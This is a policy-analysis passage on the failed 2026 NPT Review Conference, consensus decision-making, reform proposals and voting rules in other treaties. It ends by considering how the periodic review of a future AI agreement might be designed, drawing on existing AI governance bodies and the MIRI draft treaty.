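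The commitments of 1995, 2000 and 2010 also stand, since no conference has cancelled them. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, regrets that members missed the chance to reaffirm them. Saar, in *No Outcome, No Excuse*, reports that the New Agenda Coalition and Austria found the disarmament language in the last draft too weak and warned against treating it as a precedent. They had less to regret, because they wanted to keep the wording of 2000 and 2010, and a draft that nobody adopted cannot replace it.

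Members do lose whatever was new in the draft. In 2026 this was mainly a change in how the nuclear-weapon states answer for their record. Flatoff and Kimball write that the next conference would have held structured discussions of those states' national reports. According to Elbahtimy, the nuclear-weapon states had already weakened this proposal. Early drafts required them to present their reports in interactive sessions in every review cycle. The last draft required this only in the next cycle and in a "private plenary", which would probably have excluded international organisations and campaigners.

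The United States, with Japan's support, tried to save these paragraphs by moving them into a separate decision. Chatham House reported that Russia, China and Iran blocked that decision. China objected to picking one part out of a package.

The harm done by a failed conference depends on what members would have done if they had adopted the text. Governments never carried out many of the commitments they accepted in 2000 and 2010, so losing a draft probably does less harm than its list of promises suggests.

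### Two views of the damage

Kofi Annan, then the UN Secretary-General, wrote after the 2005 conference that its failure "will not break the NPT-based regime". He argued in *Break the nuclear deadlock* that the vast majority of members recognised the treaty's lasting benefits. But he also described a "dual crisis of compliance and confidence" and called for urgent repairs to all three parts of the bargain.

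The Russian foreign ministry took a more relaxed view. Andrei Belousov, who had led the Russian delegation, told a seminar in June 2026 that his government did not regard the missing document as a tragedy. According to RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency, he pointed out that the treaty was still in force and that all members had reaffirmed their commitment to it and agreed to continue the reviews. At the closing meeting, Russia's delegate had said the conference fulfilled its mandate to review the treaty. Article VIII supports that claim, because it requires a review but not an agreed document. However, Russia had blocked the 2022 document, so it had a reason to say that little was lost.

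President Viet disagreed. Before the conference, he warned that the NPT might lose its credibility if another conference failed, and afterwards he called the third failure "disastrous for this regime". As president, he had a reason to stress the stakes, but Elbahtimy, who had no draft to defend, reached a similar conclusion. Some people had argued before the conference that members did not need a consensus document because the treaty's technical work continues without one, an argument Elbahtimy calls "self-soothing". He thinks a treaty is strong only as long as governments accept its authority and keep investing in it, and that three failures in a row show members no longer agree even on what the treaty is about.

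Saar explains that the shared language of an agreed text lets governments know what to expect from one another and keeps them talking when relations are bad. *A Broken Bargain?* (2026), published by the think tank BASIC, warns that governments increasingly treat the treaty's obligations as separate when they were meant to reinforce one another. If that continues, non-nuclear-weapon states may see less reason to meet their own.

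Belousov and Elbahtimy can both be right, because they are partly talking about different things. Belousov means that the treaty is legally in force, and Elbahtimy means that governments are less willing to put effort into it. The American delegate did not fully accept either view. He wanted Iran held to its obligations under the treaty, but said the conference might have marked "the end of the relevancy of the Review Conference process".

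Elbahtimy shows that members are divided, but not that the lack of an agreed document made the division worse. Saar compares the NPT to a seismograph, which records earthquakes but does not cause them. If the comparison is right, an agreed text in 2026 would have left most of the underlying disputes unresolved.

### Withdrawals, new arsenals and lapsed treaties

If failed conferences did serious damage, the years after them should look worse than the years after successful ones. The table lists some of the main events between conferences.

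| Conference | Result | Before the next conference |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Agreed | The CTBT opened for signature; India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons |
| 2000 | Agreed | The United States left the ABM Treaty; North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT; Libya gave up a secret weapons programme |
| 2005 | Failed | North Korea carried out its first nuclear test; Russia and the United States signed New START |
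| 2010 | Agreed | New START came into force; North Korea tested again; Russia annexed Crimea |
| 2015 | Failed | Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the United States later left the deal; the US-Russian treaty on intermediate-range missiles ended |
| 2022 | Failed | Russia suspended its part in New START, which then expired; Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites |

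There is no clear link between the outcome of review conferences and the spread of nuclear weapons. North Korea is the only member to have announced its withdrawal and gone through with it, and it did so in January 2003, less than three years after the 2000 conference, the most successful review. In February 2005, before that year's conference opened, it said it had nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, tested nuclear weapons in 1998, three years after the successful 1995 conference. Timing alone is poor evidence of a conference's effect. North Korea left during a confrontation with the United States over secret uranium enrichment, and the document agreed in 2000 had little to do with it.

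More recent threats to leave also have other explanations. In June 2025 Iran's foreign ministry said that parliament was preparing a bill to withdraw, but Israel had begun bombing the country days earlier. At the 2026 conference New Zealand warned that some governments without nuclear weapons might be reconsidering their promise not to acquire them. Saar connects the warning with a debate in Europe about nuclear deterrence, including Polish remarks about the country's own "nuclear potential". Russia's war in Ukraine is a much more likely cause of that debate than the lack of a final document.

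The number of nuclear weapons has fallen after failed conferences as well as successful ones. Annan put the world total at 27,000 in 2005. SIPRI estimated about 15,850 at the start of 2015 and about 12,240 at the start of 2025. The decline was much slower in the second decade, when the 2015 and 2022 conferences failed. But most of the decline came from dismantling retired weapons, and fewer of those were left. China's arsenal grew from about 260 warheads to about 600 between 2015 and 2025. *Slow Drift Towards Catastrophe* (Ballawar, 2026) notes that it is growing faster than any other.

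The pessimists' strongest case is the end of New START, which left Russia and the United States with no agreed limits on their arsenals for the first time since 1972. Meier warned in October 2015 that New START and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles were at risk, and both have since ended. But he expected the damage to come from tensions between NATO and Russia, which could also make a review conference fail. The fact that the treaties ended around the same time as conferences failed is therefore weak evidence that one caused the other.

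Timing also limits how much the conferences can explain, since Russia invaded Ukraine before the 2022 conference and New START expired almost three months before the 2026 one. But the absence of a wave of withdrawals does not prove the optimists right. Governments might lose faith in the treaty over decades and act on it only in a crisis, and one completed withdrawal in more than fifty years is not enough to measure a trend.

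### Signs of waning interest

Governments and newspapers might lose interest in the reviews long before any member leaves. To test this, Meier counted articles about each conference in six major newspapers over six weeks, and found 87 in 1995, 22 in 2000, 34 in 2005, 68 in 2010 and only 13 in 2015. He fears a vicious circle in which failure reduces political attention, so negotiators get less guidance from their governments and agreement becomes harder still.

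His figures fit that theory badly. The successful 2000 conference got fewer articles than the failed 2005 one, and coverage then doubled for 2010. Coverage was also low in 2015 before anyone knew that the conference would fail. The count may show that interest was already weak that year, but it doesn't show that an earlier failure had weakened it.

Attendance followed a similar pattern, but the latest figure is more worrying. Attendance rose from 153 states in 2005 to 172 in 2010, even though the 2005 conference failed. Flatoff and Kimball give a figure of 130 for 2026. If the counts are comparable, this is a large drop after the failures of 2015 and 2022, though the cost of sending diplomats to New York for four weeks may have contributed.

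Meier also argues that failure leaves non-proliferation without guidance. In 2015 many non-nuclear-weapon states refused stricter rules because they saw too little progress on disarmament. Members also made no progress on rules for withdrawal, such as a proposal to keep safeguards on nuclear technology that a state acquired as a member, even after it leaves. This gap could matter greatly if another member followed North Korea out of the treaty. But the successful 2010 conference did not close it, so the failed conferences cannot be the only reason it is still open.

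Other nonproliferation work went ahead without the reviews. Meier himself notes that the IAEA had made great progress since 2010 in adapting its inspections to individual countries, though the 2015 conference never reached consensus on that approach. Less than eight weeks after that conference failed, Iran signed its nuclear deal with six powers and agreed to apply the Additional Protocol.

### Whether the treaty restrains its members

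How much a weaker NPT would matter depends on how much the treaty does now. NTI, an American group that works to reduce nuclear risks, credits the NPT and the arrangements around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. Annan mentioned forecasts of 25 or more. There are nine nuclear-armed states today, but the forecasts may have been wrong, since nuclear weapons are expensive and many countries that could have built them had American protection.

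Comparing members with non-members does not settle the matter. Governments that never wanted nuclear weapons lose little by joining, so members would build fewer weapons even if the treaty had no effect. Researchers have used two approaches to get around this:

- Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke (2007), in *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, modelled which states started a weapons programme and which ended up with weapons, allowing for their technology, wealth and security threats. Members were less likely to start a programme, but the authors found no sign that the treaty had reduced proliferation in the world as a whole.
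- Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016), in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, also estimated how inclined each government was to join treaties in the first place, and allowed for that in their comparison. They still found that the NPT had played an important part in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons.

The second study deals more directly with the problem of who joins, so it is better evidence that the treaty restrains its members. Both studies rest on a small number of weapons programmes, and a hidden difference between members and non-members could still distort the results. Both also measure the effect of membership, not of review conferences. Nearly every state is now a member, and a conference succeeds or fails for all members at once, so researchers have no comparison group for a failed review.

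### From a joint statement to a ban treaty

The clearest effect of failed conferences has been on which forums governments use. The main example is the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), although its origins go back to the successful 2010 conference. That conference's final document expressed "deep concern at the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons", and a group of governments took this sentence as a mandate.

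In May 2012 Switzerland read out a statement on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons for 16 states. The group had grown to 80 states by April 2013 and 155 by October 2014. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what nuclear explosions would do to people, cities and the climate. At the first, in Oslo, relief organisations said that nobody could provide adequate help after a detonation. The Mexican chair of the second concluded that it was time to start work on a legally binding agreement.

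Austria ended the third conference, in December 2014, with a pledge to help "fill the legal gap for the prohibition and elimination of nuclear weapons". Other governments could sign it, and 66 had done so before the 2015 review opened. The total was 107 when the review ended and 108 ten days later, on 1 June, and about twenty more signed after that. Most of the growth came while delegations were still negotiating, so governments were probably reacting more to what the nuclear-weapon states were offering on disarmament than to the final dispute over the Middle East.

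The split over the humanitarian initiative also came before the conference failed. EU members disagreed about it so much that they could not write a common position for the 2015 conference, the first time this had happened since 1997. The pledge's signatories were divided too. Meier explains that some, including Austria, saw the initiative as a way to strengthen the NPT and put pressure on the nuclear-weapon states, while others had given up on gradual disarmament and wanted to negotiate a ban outside the NPT. Both groups could sign the pledge because it did not explicitly call for a ban treaty.

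The failure of the 2015 conference helped those who wanted a ban on nuclear weapons. The draft final document had recommended a working group on disarmament under the UN General Assembly that would decide by consensus, so the nuclear-weapon states could have blocked a recommendation for a ban if they had taken part. After the conference failed to adopt the draft, the Assembly set up a working group that did not require consensus, and in August 2016 the group voted to recommend negotiations on a ban. Governments adopted the resulting treaty in July 2017, and it came into force in January 2021.

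Supporters of a ban had a majority in the UN General Assembly and might have gone there even if the 2015 draft had passed. But they would have had to abandon or ignore a working group they had just accepted by consensus. The failure most likely brought the ban treaty forward by some years but did not create the demand for it.

The treaty now has 75 members, and another 26 states have signed but not yet ratified it, according to nuclear-news' *‘Nuclear weapons do not make us safer’* (2026), which reprints a UN report. Together these states are just over half of the world's total. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, and neither have the NATO countries, Japan, South Korea or Australia, which rely on American nuclear protection (Democracy Now!, *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty*, 2026).

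Members of the nuclear ban treaty held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. They adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus. They also agreed to create an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off setting up a trust fund for it (Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026)). The declaration rejects "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies" (Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026)). Such language is much easier to agree on without the governments that practise deterrence.

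Meier feared that a separate route to a ban would divide the NPT's members further. So far the damage to the reviews has been smaller. Supporters of the ban have stayed in the NPT, and they accepted a brief mention of their treaty in the 2022 draft. The last draft of 2026 also mentioned it, and that passage did not cause the conference to fail. The greater harm is that the two camps now do part of their work separately, and supporters of the ban can agree on strong rules that no nuclear-armed state has accepted.

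Other disputes have also moved to different forums. The Arab states took the proposal for a Middle East zone to the General Assembly, and Iran's nuclear programme is before the Security Council again. Arete News reports that the IAEA can no longer account continuously for Iran's enriched uranium, while Iran says the war made inspections impossible. Agreeing on a paragraph about Iran in May would not have restored the inspectors' access.

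### No new commitments before 2031

Lost time is the easiest consequence to measure. NPT members last agreed on new substantive commitments in May 2010, and their next chance to do so at a review conference is in 2031. The first preparatory session for that conference will be in 2028. In 2026 the Netherlands and several other governments proposed dropping one preparatory session and holding the next conference in 2030, but they presented the idea the day before the 2026 conference ended and found too little support. Even if the 2031 conference succeeds, members will have gone 21 years without agreeing on new substantive commitments.

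Parts of the 2010 plan, such as its passage on New START, are out of date. Members have never agreed on a text about the fighting around Ukraine's nuclear plants or the attacks on safeguarded sites in Iran. Germany said in 2026 that the treaty must be able to respond to risks from artificial intelligence and cyber capabilities, but Saar considers the review process unprepared for them.

The nuclear-weapon states do not need a review conference to limit their weapons. Kimball proposes that all five freeze their long-range missile launchers and bombers at current numbers, with verification, while they work on further agreements. The day before the 2026 conference ended, France, the United Kingdom and the United States called for talks among the five on transparency and reducing risks. China had already said it had no interest in the American version of that proposal. It saw the proposal as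 an attempt to shift the burden of disarmament onto others.

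## Reaching decisions when one state objects

The NPT has 191 members, and in practice any one of them can stop a final document. If each government independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a given text, the chance that all 191 would accept it would be about 15 per cent (0.99¹⁹¹). If each had a 99.9 per cent chance, it would be about 83 per cent. For an even chance of unanimous acceptance, each government could refuse only about once in 276 conferences.

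Absent states cannot object, so low attendance makes consensus a little more likely. If each government independently accepted with a probability of 0.99, the chance of consensus would be 15 per cent with all 191 states present and 27 per cent with the 130 that came in 2026. With a probability of 0.999, the chances would be 83 and 88 per cent. Deciding by vote would make far more difference. If each of the 191 governments accepted with a probability of only 0.9, a two-thirds majority would be practically certain, while the chance of consensus would be about two in a billion.

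### Why the arithmetic misleads

Most members accept almost any final draft, so the size of the membership is a smaller obstacle than these figures suggest. Three states openly objected in 2015, and only Russia did in 2022. Flatoff and Kimball attribute the 2026 deadlock to disputes among "a handful of states". If five governments each have a 0.7 probability of accepting and all the others are certain to accept, the chance of consensus is 17 per cent, almost the same as with 191 governments at 0.99. But a president facing five difficult governments should spend the last week with those five, because making the text blander for everyone else would not help.

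Governments also don't decide independently. Members of a bloc tend to take the same position, so if the Arab states follow Egypt, about twenty decisions become one and consensus is more likely than the model predicts. Adversaries take opposing positions. In 2026 the wording on Iran that satisfied Washington was unacceptable to Tehran. If each government had a 50 per cent chance of accepting a draft and they decided independently, there would be a 25 per cent chance that both accepted it. But if no draft could satisfy both, the real chance was zero.

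The model also assumes a fixed text. In practice, the conference president rewrites the text to remove objections, which makes consensus more likely, but a government that knows it can block the result has a reason to hold out for more concessions.

### For and against consensus

Sergio Duarte, the president in 2005, adapted Churchill's remark about democracy, telling du Preez that consensus is perhaps the worst way to decide matters of national security, "except for all the other ways". He thought that "consensus minus one", in which the members go ahead despite a single objection, would produce more division than results. He also thought that an agreement cannot last if it does not serve its parties' interests, and that new procedures are "a poor substitute for the lack of will".

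The nuclear-weapon states have a more practical reason to prefer consensus, since they would often lose votes. At a conference of 130 states, a two-thirds majority is 87 votes if everyone votes. About a hundred states have joined or signed the ban treaty, so its supporters could almost pass a disarmament text by themselves if most of them attended. The roughly forty nuclear-weapon states and allies could not block it. A review conference that voted regularly might soon produce strong disarmament texts that no nuclear-weapon state had accepted, as the ban treaty's members already do.

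Duarte also gave some evidence against his own view. He told du Preez that governments had "time and again" downgraded or rejected disarmament agreements they had all adopted by consensus, and he cited the outcomes of 1995 and 2000 as partial examples. If governments ignore what they have accepted, consensus protects commitments less than its defenders suppose. Potter and Bidgood (2025), in *Waiting for Godot at the 2026 NPT Review Conference*, make the same point and add that a consensus text may reflect only a very low common denominator. They consider the adoption of such a text a "dubious metric" of success.

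A working group convened by the think tank BASIC argued that judging a conference by whether it adopts a consensus document is a barrier to success, because such documents often contain vague and infeasible promises (BASIC, 2021). The diplomats who run the meetings mostly disagree. BASIC's *The False Binary* (2026) quotes Harold Agyeman of Ghana, who chaired the 2025 preparatory session, as saying that members "cannot afford" another conference without an outcome document.

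Both sides have a point, because a final document serves two purposes. It records promises, and a promise means little from a government that was outvoted. It also records what most members think of each other's conduct, which does not require the consent of the government being criticized. The consensus practice lets a single government block both.

### Meeting more often

Canada wanted to change the institutional arrangements around the conferences. The NPT has no secretariat and no body that can act between meetings. As Johnson explains, the IAEA's mandate covers safeguards agreements, not the treaty as a whole. Ireland, Canada and others called this gap the "institutional deficit". When North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, nobody had the authority to call the members together.

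The Canadian government began a campaign to fill the gap before the 2005 conference and kept it up for a decade, according to *Overcoming the NPT’s “institutional deficit”*, a history of the effort. It wanted three things:

- The members would meet every year.
- A standing body of past, present and future chairs would work between the meetings.
- Members could hold extraordinary meetings in a crisis.

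The Canadian Pugwash Group, a disarmament network, described an early version in which a bureau of ambassadors could call the emergency sessions. It also complained that the treaty provided no means even of reading the reports that governments filed.

The proposals won some support, but governments less interested in being held to account opposed them. Members never adopted the proposals, and the next cycle still has three preparatory sessions and a conference.

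A standing bureau would probably have been more useful than the annual meetings. Potter (2023) observes in *Behind the Scenes* that very few delegations still have anyone who attended the 2010 or 2015 conferences. Diplomats repeat their predecessors' statements without knowing how flexible they had been in private. A bureau of experienced chairs could preserve some of that knowledge. Annual meetings would give members more chances to agree, but each would follow the same consensus practice, so one objector could still block agreement.

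The Dutch-led proposal of 2026 for a shorter review cycle would have saved money and brought the next attempt forward, but it included no way to deal with a state that objects. Elbahtimy was surprised that its sponsors put it forward, since basic consultations would have shown them how little support it had.

### Questioning the nuclear-weapon states about their reports

Most recent reform efforts have focused on accountability. The 2022 conference set up a working group on the review process, and the United Nations' *Report of the working group on further strengthening the review process* (2023) lists 101 participating states. They met in Vienna for five days in July 2023, mostly in private and without a general debate or a list of speakers. Potter says that delegates spoke without scripts and appeared to listen to one another.

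States parties came to the working group with different ideas of what was wrong. The European Leadership Network's *An overview of State Parties’ proposals submitted to the Working Group* (2024) sets out their proposed remedies side by side, and some of them contradict each other. One proposal would have required the preparatory sessions to produce recommendations by consensus, which they have never managed. Another would have had them stop trying and concentrate on collecting views and sorting proposals for the conference.

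The idea with the most support was to make the five nuclear-weapon states discuss their national reports with the other members. Jarmo Viinanen of Finland, the chair, proposed a standard template for the reports. Each of the five would state the number, type and status of its warheads, the number of its delivery vehicles, its modernisation plans and its stock of fissile material for military use. It would also report what it had done to reduce the role of nuclear weapons in its military doctrine. France, the United Kingdom and the United States were willing to set aside time for such discussions.

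Russia objected on several grounds. It wanted each nuclear-weapon state to decide for itself how open to be, and it wanted all members to report, whether or not they had nuclear weapons. It opposed panels of outside experts, as did Egypt, and warned that too much dialogue might lead people to "get off topic". It also complained about the cost of frequent reporting, which bemused other delegates. China argued that a state does not disarm by reporting, and Egypt replied that disarmament still depends on it.

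On the last day, the Philippines proposed a modest compromise. Future meetings would reserve time for questions about the reports, and the preparatory sessions would keep discussing the other ideas. Brazil, Canada and Ireland helped revise it. Late that evening, the Chinese ambassador said China would accept the text if it did not refer to Viinanen's draft. Iran, which had raised procedural objections all week, did not object. Only Russia held out, demanding substantial changes after saying earlier that day that it was too late to get instructions from Moscow. Viinanen gave up and issued 26 recommendations as his own working paper.

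The members tried again at the 2025 preparatory session. *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting* (Kimball, 2025) reports that they came close to agreeing on a package. According to Potter and Bidgood, the main obstacle this time was China, which insisted that countries under American nuclear protection also report on those arrangements. The demand had some logic, since several of these countries host American nuclear bombs, but the other governments did not accept it.

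By the last draft of 2026, three years of concessions meant to satisfy Russia and China had reduced the plan to a discussion in a private meeting, in the next cycle only. Viinanen's template would have shown members how many warheads each state had. They would have learned much less from a private discussion of whatever a state chose to report, and Russia and China still refused to adopt the plan on its own.

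Potter and Bidgood call transparency and reporting "fundamentally procedural matters", meaning that these do not address the treaty's worst problems. The description also suggests that a president could have got round the objectors by putting the timetable for discussing the reports to a vote, since procedural decisions need only a simple majority. Russia and China would surely have replied that the subject was substantive, and no president has tested the argument.

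### Splitting the text or recording dissent

In 1995 the members adopted three decisions and a resolution as separate texts. Reformers often recommend this format because a dispute over one subject need not block agreement on the others. It worked on a small scale in 2022, when the members created the working group after Russia rejected the main document. In 2026 the United States tried to save the review-process paragraphs in the same way, but failed.

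The 1995 texts were formally separate but formed a single bargain. China's 2026 complaint about a "selective approach", quoted in the United Nations account, followed the same reasoning. A government that makes concessions on disarmament to gain something on safeguards loses that gain if the members adopt only the disarmament chapter. Splitting the text therefore works best for subjects that nobody is trading for concessions elsewhere. The 2022 decision was easy because it committed governments only to a week of talks.

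Robert Einhorn, a former American official, proposed recording the disagreements in the final document. In *The NPT Review Process* (Einhorn 2016), he complained that the reviews produce "high drama" but rarely strengthen the treaty. He also noted that the treaty says little about how to conduct them, so the members are free to change their methods. In *The 2020 NPT Review Conference* (Einhorn 2020), he recommended preparing a "Plan B", a final document with both agreed and disputed parts. As Potter and Bidgood describe his options, the text could say that some members believe one thing and others another. It could also combine a high-level declaration of support for the treaty with a list of agreed recommendations and a list of those that lacked consensus.

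Two earlier conferences did something like this. The 1985 declaration recorded the disagreement over a test ban, and in 2010 the president wrote the review of the past in his own name. Einhorn's method would suit subjects on which governments have firm, opposing views, such as the ban treaty or nuclear sharing. A future conference could at least establish how many members supported each recommendation, which no draft since 2010 has done.

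However, the members would still have to adopt the document by consensus, so each would have to accept how its own position and its critics' positions were described. They could argue for days over whether "some", "many" or "most" states held a view. The method also does little for a government that wants the conference to take a position. In 2026 the United States wanted the conference to address Iran's conduct, and a sentence attributing the criticism to "many" members might not have satisfied it.

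### A vote that nobody called

Chairs who cannot get agreement on a summary normally issue it as a working paper under their own name, which does not commit any government. Iran challenged this practice at the preparatory session that followed the 2023 working group. It accused the chair, Viinanen, of Western bias and said it would block the listing of his summary in any form. Russia also called the summary unbalanced, and China questioned whether a chair could make recommendations to the next session.

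Potter writes that the members could have forced a vote, which Iran "certainly would have lost". Viinanen was not prepared to force one. He withdrew the summary, arguing that a chair's right to issue a paper includes the right not to issue it. Potter calls this an "extraordinarily dangerous precedent", because one government had overridden the majority and erased the record of a two-week meeting.

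This was a better occasion for a vote than any final document has been. The paper bound nobody, so outvoting Iran would not have imposed anything on it, and the majority could have carried out the decision by publishing the text. Members had become so afraid of voting that Iran could block even a description of what others had said about it. Viinanen may have worried that Iran would retaliate at later sessions, but giving way invited other governments to make the same threat.

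Potter hoped that the setback might push states to seek agreement on a much smaller set of new measures, or to debate when they should vote. President Viet tried the smaller set in 2026 with an eight-page draft, but nobody has tried to open a debate on voting.

### How other treaties decide

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Once a chemical is on its list, the members can tighten the limits on it without amending the treaty. They first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided that it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The new limits bind every member without ratification, including those that voted against them, normally six months after the official notice. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify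 it.

In September 2007 the members used this procedure to phase out hydrochlorofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerants, sooner. They moved the main phase-out date from 2030 to 2020 for developed countries and from 2040 to 2030 for developing ones, with small allowances for servicing old equipment. They agreed by consensus, as they have on every other adjustment so far. The possibility of a vote probably helped them agree, because a lone objector who cannot block the result does better to bargain for an allowance.

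The protocol also has experts assess the facts before members negotiate. Members must reassess the controls at least every four years, using reports from expert panels on the science of the ozone layer, the environmental effects, and the technology and its costs. Diplomats can still disagree over who should pay, but they start from a shared account of the problem. NPT members have no comparable process for assessing disarmament.

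Members of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention can decide questions of substance by a two-thirds majority of those voting, after a delay of 24 hours. In June 2018 they voted 82 to 24, over Russia's opposition, to let the convention's inspectorate identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The inspectorate set up a team, which concluded in April 2020 that the Syrian air force had carried out three chemical attacks in March 2017. A year later the members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office in the convention's organisation.

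NPT members could hardly have taken these decisions by consensus, because the accused state and its main ally both had a seat. Yet the convention's own review conferences of 2018 and 2023 ended without an agreed report, although members could have used the same voting rule. Governments that were willing to outvote Russia to start an investigation evidently saw little use in outvoting it to adopt a declaration.

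The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and its members decide by consensus in practice. On the last day of their 2001 review conference, the United States proposed ending the mandate for talks on a system of checks. The others would not agree, so the conference adjourned for a year. When it resumed in November 2002, the members accepted a modest programme of annual meetings on subjects such as national laws and the security of dangerous germs. In 2006 they added a support office with three staff.

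The result resembles part of what Canada wanted for the NPT. The annual meetings have kept experts in touch, and the office gives the convention some continuity. But the members still do not have the inspectors most of them wanted in 2001. More meetings did not overcome an important government's determined objection.

Members of the nuclear ban treaty (TPNW) reached consensus at their first review conference, under Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa, where no nuclear-armed state could object. *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* quotes their declaration, which promised dialogue with states "both party and not party to the treaty". Arete News reports that even this group put off the question of long-term funding for victims.

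### What outvoted governments do

Majority decisions work best when the majority can carry them out without help from the states it outvoted. Although Syria refused to cooperate, the chemical weapons inspectorate could still hire investigators, interview witnesses abroad and publish its findings. Syria and Russia both rejected the investigators' authority but stayed in the treaty. The votes led to an official finding that Syria could not block, though they did not make Syria fully disclose its weapons.

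A vote achieves much less if the losers have to change their own behaviour. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted by 25 to 7 to suspend commercial whaling. Its treaty lets members opt out of such a decision by objecting in time. Norway did so and still hunts whales. Japan eventually accepted the ban but went on killing whales under scientific research permits. After losing another vote in 2018, it left the commission and resumed commercial whaling in 2019. The ban failed with the governments that cared most about whaling, but it still had a large effect because most whaling countries stopped.

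The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is a similar case. India blocked the text in the Conference on Disarmament in August 1996, so Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3 and opened it for signature. But the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 listed states ratify it, and India, which is one of them, has never signed.

An outvoted government may also stay and obstruct. At the UN climate conference in Doha in December 2012, the president declared a decision adopted while Russia was trying to object. The following June, Russia, Belarus and Ukraine held up the agenda of one of the climate treaty's working bodies for an entire two-week session because they wanted a discussion of how the members take decisions. Duarte's warning about division was right in this case, though the Doha decision stood.

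The Montreal Protocol avoids most of these problems because its members have reasons to comply even with limits they dislike. A fund pays developing countries for the agreed extra costs of complying, and the treaty restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it. Affordable substitutes also became available. A government could withdraw on a year's notice, but none has. If the NPT's members copied the protocol's voting rule without these incentives, they could pass decisions but could not make the nuclear-weapon states follow them.

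Voting would therefore be useful to NPT members mainly for decisions that don't require the objectors to act, such as publishing a chair's summary, setting a timetable for questions about national reports or appointing a standing bureau. Russia could stay away from a discussion of its report, but the other members would still hold it and could record Russia's absence. A vote telling the United States to ratify the CTBT, or Russia to leave the Zaporizhzhia plant, would mainly show how many governments wanted it. That has some value, but a joint statement can show the same thing without abandoning the practice of deciding by consensus.

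The risk of withdrawal also depends on what the vote is about. Russia and China have little reason to leave a treaty that recognises them as nuclear-weapon states, and a vote on a timetable would not change that. A vote condemning Iran is riskier, because Iran's government has already threatened to leave.

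## Designing the periodic review of an AI agreement

As of December 2026, no treaty limits how capable an AI system may be. Governments have a convention on AI and human rights, a scientific panel at the United Nations, a series of summits and some talks between the United States and China. Researchers have drafted treaties with training limits and inspectors. The most detailed draft copies its review clause almost word for word from the NPT, so an AI treaty could inherit the NPT's problems.

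### What governments and researchers have written so far

The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states, opened a Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join, and the United States, Canada and Japan have signed. Members promise to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but the convention leaves out national security and does not limit what developers may build. Each member reports within two years of joining and periodically after that. The members' conference meets when needed rather than at fixed intervals, and adopts its rules of procedure by consensus. Every member must accept an amendment before it takes effect, which makes the convention even harder to amend than the NPT.

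The UN General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025, both limited to non-military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who summarise the evidence every year without recommending policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Its co-chairs produce a summary, and it cannot make binding decisions. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, so the panel could start work even though the United States, the leading AI power, voted against.

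AI summits have taken place since 2023 at Bletchley Park and in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The host drafts a declaration, and each government decides whether to sign it. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign in Paris in February 2025, but about sixty other participants signed. In Seoul, sixteen companies had promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit, but nobody was responsible for checking whether they did.

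The United States and China also talk directly. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November and said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. The US Treasury secretary said the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, so a later meeting would have no agreed wording to review.

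The fullest draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban developers from using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train a model, and would require approval for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Several well-known models of 2025 were trained with more than 10²⁴ operations.

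An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus, and a technical body would carry out inspections. The Council would convene a review conference of all treaty members every three years. Article XIV of the draft gives this conference the same purpose that Article VIII of the NPT gives its review conferences, but no voting rule and no power to change anything. Amendments would take effect as soon as the Council's members agreed on them, and other treaty members could only make recommendations.

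| Instrument | Review | Decisions | Changes to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | National reports; conference with no fixed interval | Consensus on the rules of procedure | Every member must accept |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Yearly report and yearly meeting | Co-chairs' summary, not binding | General Assembly resolution |
| AI summits | None required | Each government signs or declines | A new declaration each time |
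| US-China talks | None published | Both must agree | No published agreement to change |
| MIRI draft | Conference every three years | Consensus of the Executive Council | Consensus of the Executive Council |

In their notes on Article XIV, Scher and colleagues write that NPT members have never amended the treaty but have adapted it through consensus at review conferences. They published this in November 2025, fifteen years after the last review conference that reached consensus on substance.

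### How far the comparison with the NPT holds

An AI treaty that limited training would resemble the NPT in several ways. A few states lead the technology. The other members would give something up in exchange for a promise of shared benefits. In the MIRI draft, these benefits are continued access to AI chips and to uses of AI that count as safe under the treaty. Capable states might also stay out. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that the NATO countries and China would sign, but that some states with less computing power would not.

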